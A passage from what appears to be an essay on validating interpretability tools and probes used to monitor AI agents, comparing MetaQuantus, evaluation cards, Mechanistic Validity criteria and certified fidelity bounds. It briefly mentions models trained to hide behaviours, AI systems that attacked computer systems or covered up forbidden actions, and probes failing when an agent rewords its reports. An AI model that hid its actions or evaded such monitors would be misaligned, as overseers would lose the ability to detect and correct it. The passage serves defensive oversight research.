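The company should test the probe on scenarios that were not in the training data, because a random split of its transcripts would put the same scenarios in both the training and the test data. Suppose the probe scores 0.78 on the new scenarios, while probes on the 20 random copies average 0.60. The probe's score has fallen by 0.06, but its lead over the random copies has grown from 0.04 to 0.18. The probes on the random copies apparently relied on words that recurred within the old scenarios, and the real probe relied on those words much less. The lower score is therefore better evidence for the company's claim than the original 0.84.

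Even this doesn't show that the probe helps reviewers. The company can test that directly by planting known cases in ordinary traffic and counting how many end up among the 100 transcripts reviewers will read each day. Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to that count when hidden failures are rare. To find out whether the benchmark score predicts the count, the company needs to test several tools with different scores. With ten tools, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level, so the study could miss a moderate correlation. Unless the study finds a strong correlation, the company should choose the tool that gets the most planted cases to reviewers.

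All these results apply to one version of the agent. A new version may encode the same information differently, and further training may shift the activations enough to make the alarm threshold wrong. Taylor and colleagues report that monitorability is weakening, so old evidence about a monitor may soon be out of date. A certificate should name the model version it covers, and the company should repeat at least the null controls and the planted cases for each new version. The minimum reliable difference also helps the company judge whether a lower score reflects a real change. A fall from 0.84 to 0.82 between two single runs could be noise, but a fall to 0.78 on the same benchmark would be too large to be explained that way.

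### Four existing proposals

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests explanation metrics by disturbing the input or the network. A slight disturbance should barely change a metric's scores and should not change how it ranks explanation methods, while a severe one should clearly change its scores. MetaQuantus combines the results into a number between 0 and 1, which makes metrics easy to compare.

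These checks measure whether a metric is steady and whether it reacts, but not what it reacts to. A deletion score might react strongly because a damaged network handles incomplete images differently, even if the explanation's accuracy has little to do with the reaction. For example, Efficient MPRT beat the original randomisation test for saliency maps on these checks, although it sometimes failed a null control.

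Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys and found recurring problems in how researchers document metrics, such as introducing a metric without naming the property it targets. Their evaluation card has fields for the target property, the assumptions, the validation evidence, known failures and ways to game the score. If two metrics conflict, researchers filling it in must state which property matters more for the intended use, and why. They suggest that workshops adopt the cards first and that conferences later add them to their reproducibility checklists.

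The cards would make missing evidence easier to notice, but they don't require any particular test, and the metric's inventors usually fill them in. A completed card can also contain mistakes. The published example treats a high deletion score as good, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues defined the score so that lower is better. The template has no fields for the formula or for whether higher or lower scores are better, and adding them would be an easy improvement.

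The Mechanistic Validity criteria (2026) go further by requiring specific comparisons. Criterion M6 (Construct Coverage) requires researchers to state both what an instrument is supposed to measure and what it actually measures. For circuit faithfulness, they must report whether they tested the circuit on new prompt templates, and for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), they must compare a constrained linear map with an unconstrained one. In one example, the constrained map scores 0.48 and the unconstrained map 0.51, so the constraint makes little difference. In another example, the unconstrained map scores 0.89.

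The second result is hard to interpret. Under the criterion, the constrained map may have missed part of the network's real structure, but the constraint may also make the result more specific. Running both maps on a randomised network would help. If the unconstrained map scored 0.89 there too, its high score would be due to its flexibility. The criterion includes a warning about this problem with nonlinear maps, but the comparison it requires for IIA doesn't include a random network. Another difficulty is that researchers must state what their instrument measures, which they often don't know until they have validated it.

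Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with statistical uncertainty in scores based on interventions. An evaluator first specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and uses a score Y between 0 and 1. The target is the average of Y over that whole population. If the evaluator fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with 95 per cent confidence the true average lies within

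√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the observed one. For 1,000 tests, this is 0.043. But evaluators often check their results as they go and stop when they like what they see, which makes the stated confidence too high. Asiaee's simplest remedy remains valid however often they look, but it widens the margin at 1,000 tests to about 0.095. A more efficient version needed between a tenth and a thirtieth as many tests in Asiaee's experiments.

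The method also lets evaluators focus on interventions that seem likely to reveal failures. They weight each result by the intervention's probability under the original sampling plan divided by its probability under the new one, so the weighted average still estimates the average for the original population. They still draw some interventions from the original plan to prevent extreme weights.

A tight confidence bound doesn't make a score valid. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA on random networks that couldn't do the task. If an evaluator ran about 740 tests on such a network and saw no disagreement, the formula above would certify a fidelity of at least 0.95. The certificate would be statistically correct but give no information about what the network had learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial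 or incorrect understanding among the risks of using research on networks' mechanisms for safety.

Requiring scores to lie between 0 and 1 can also change what they measure. For patching, Asiaee counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100 per cent. If a patch recovers 200 per cent of a behaviour on half the prompts and nothing on the rest, the ordinary average is 100 per cent and the capped average is 50 per cent. The cap usefully removes the influence of extreme values, but also hides that the patch overshoots.

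The four proposals serve different purposes, and a company could apply all of them to the same metric. None of them tests whether a score predicts success at overseeing a model.

### Cost, artificial cases and usefulness

*The Dead Salmons* argues that this testing is practical because most nulls need no retraining of the network, several take no more compute than running it once, and researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. Twenty random copies are enough to reach p = 0.048, but that is low enough only for a single test. If the company tried its probe on ten layers and used the Bonferroni correction, the threshold would fall to 0.005 and it would need at least 199 copies. Careful human labels and models with hidden behaviours take far more resources. It seems reasonable to require them for a monitor that can trigger or prevent serious action, but not for a tool that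 only suggests ideas to a researcher.

A more serious objection is that models trained to hide something may not resemble models that come to do so by themselves. Training the test models in several ways reduces the risk that a probe has learned the marks of one training method, but doesn't remove it. Real incidents can help, such as the cases Lindsey's team has investigated in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such cases are few, and we can't be sure what a model was computing from a record of what it did. But they are still valuable as a final test if the company doesn't use them to develop the probe.

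Some researchers would set constructs aside and judge tools by their usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety, and measuring progress by empirical feedback. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* also recommends proxy tasks that researchers can test on current models. *The Dead Salmons* shares much of this outlook but argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no null control or estimate of uncertainty.

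Usefulness is the right standard for the company's plan to choose 100 transcripts a day. If the probe finds more planted cases than any alternative, the company can use it without knowing what it detects. But the company still needs to compare the probe with good alternatives. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing the neurons only with keyword search would have made them look like the best choice.

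A proxy task also has to resemble the real work, which is harder to establish when nobody knows why a tool succeeds. If the company's probe depends on phrases such as "all tests pass", it may work well until a new agent words its reports differently. The planted cases would reveal the problem only if they came from the new agent.
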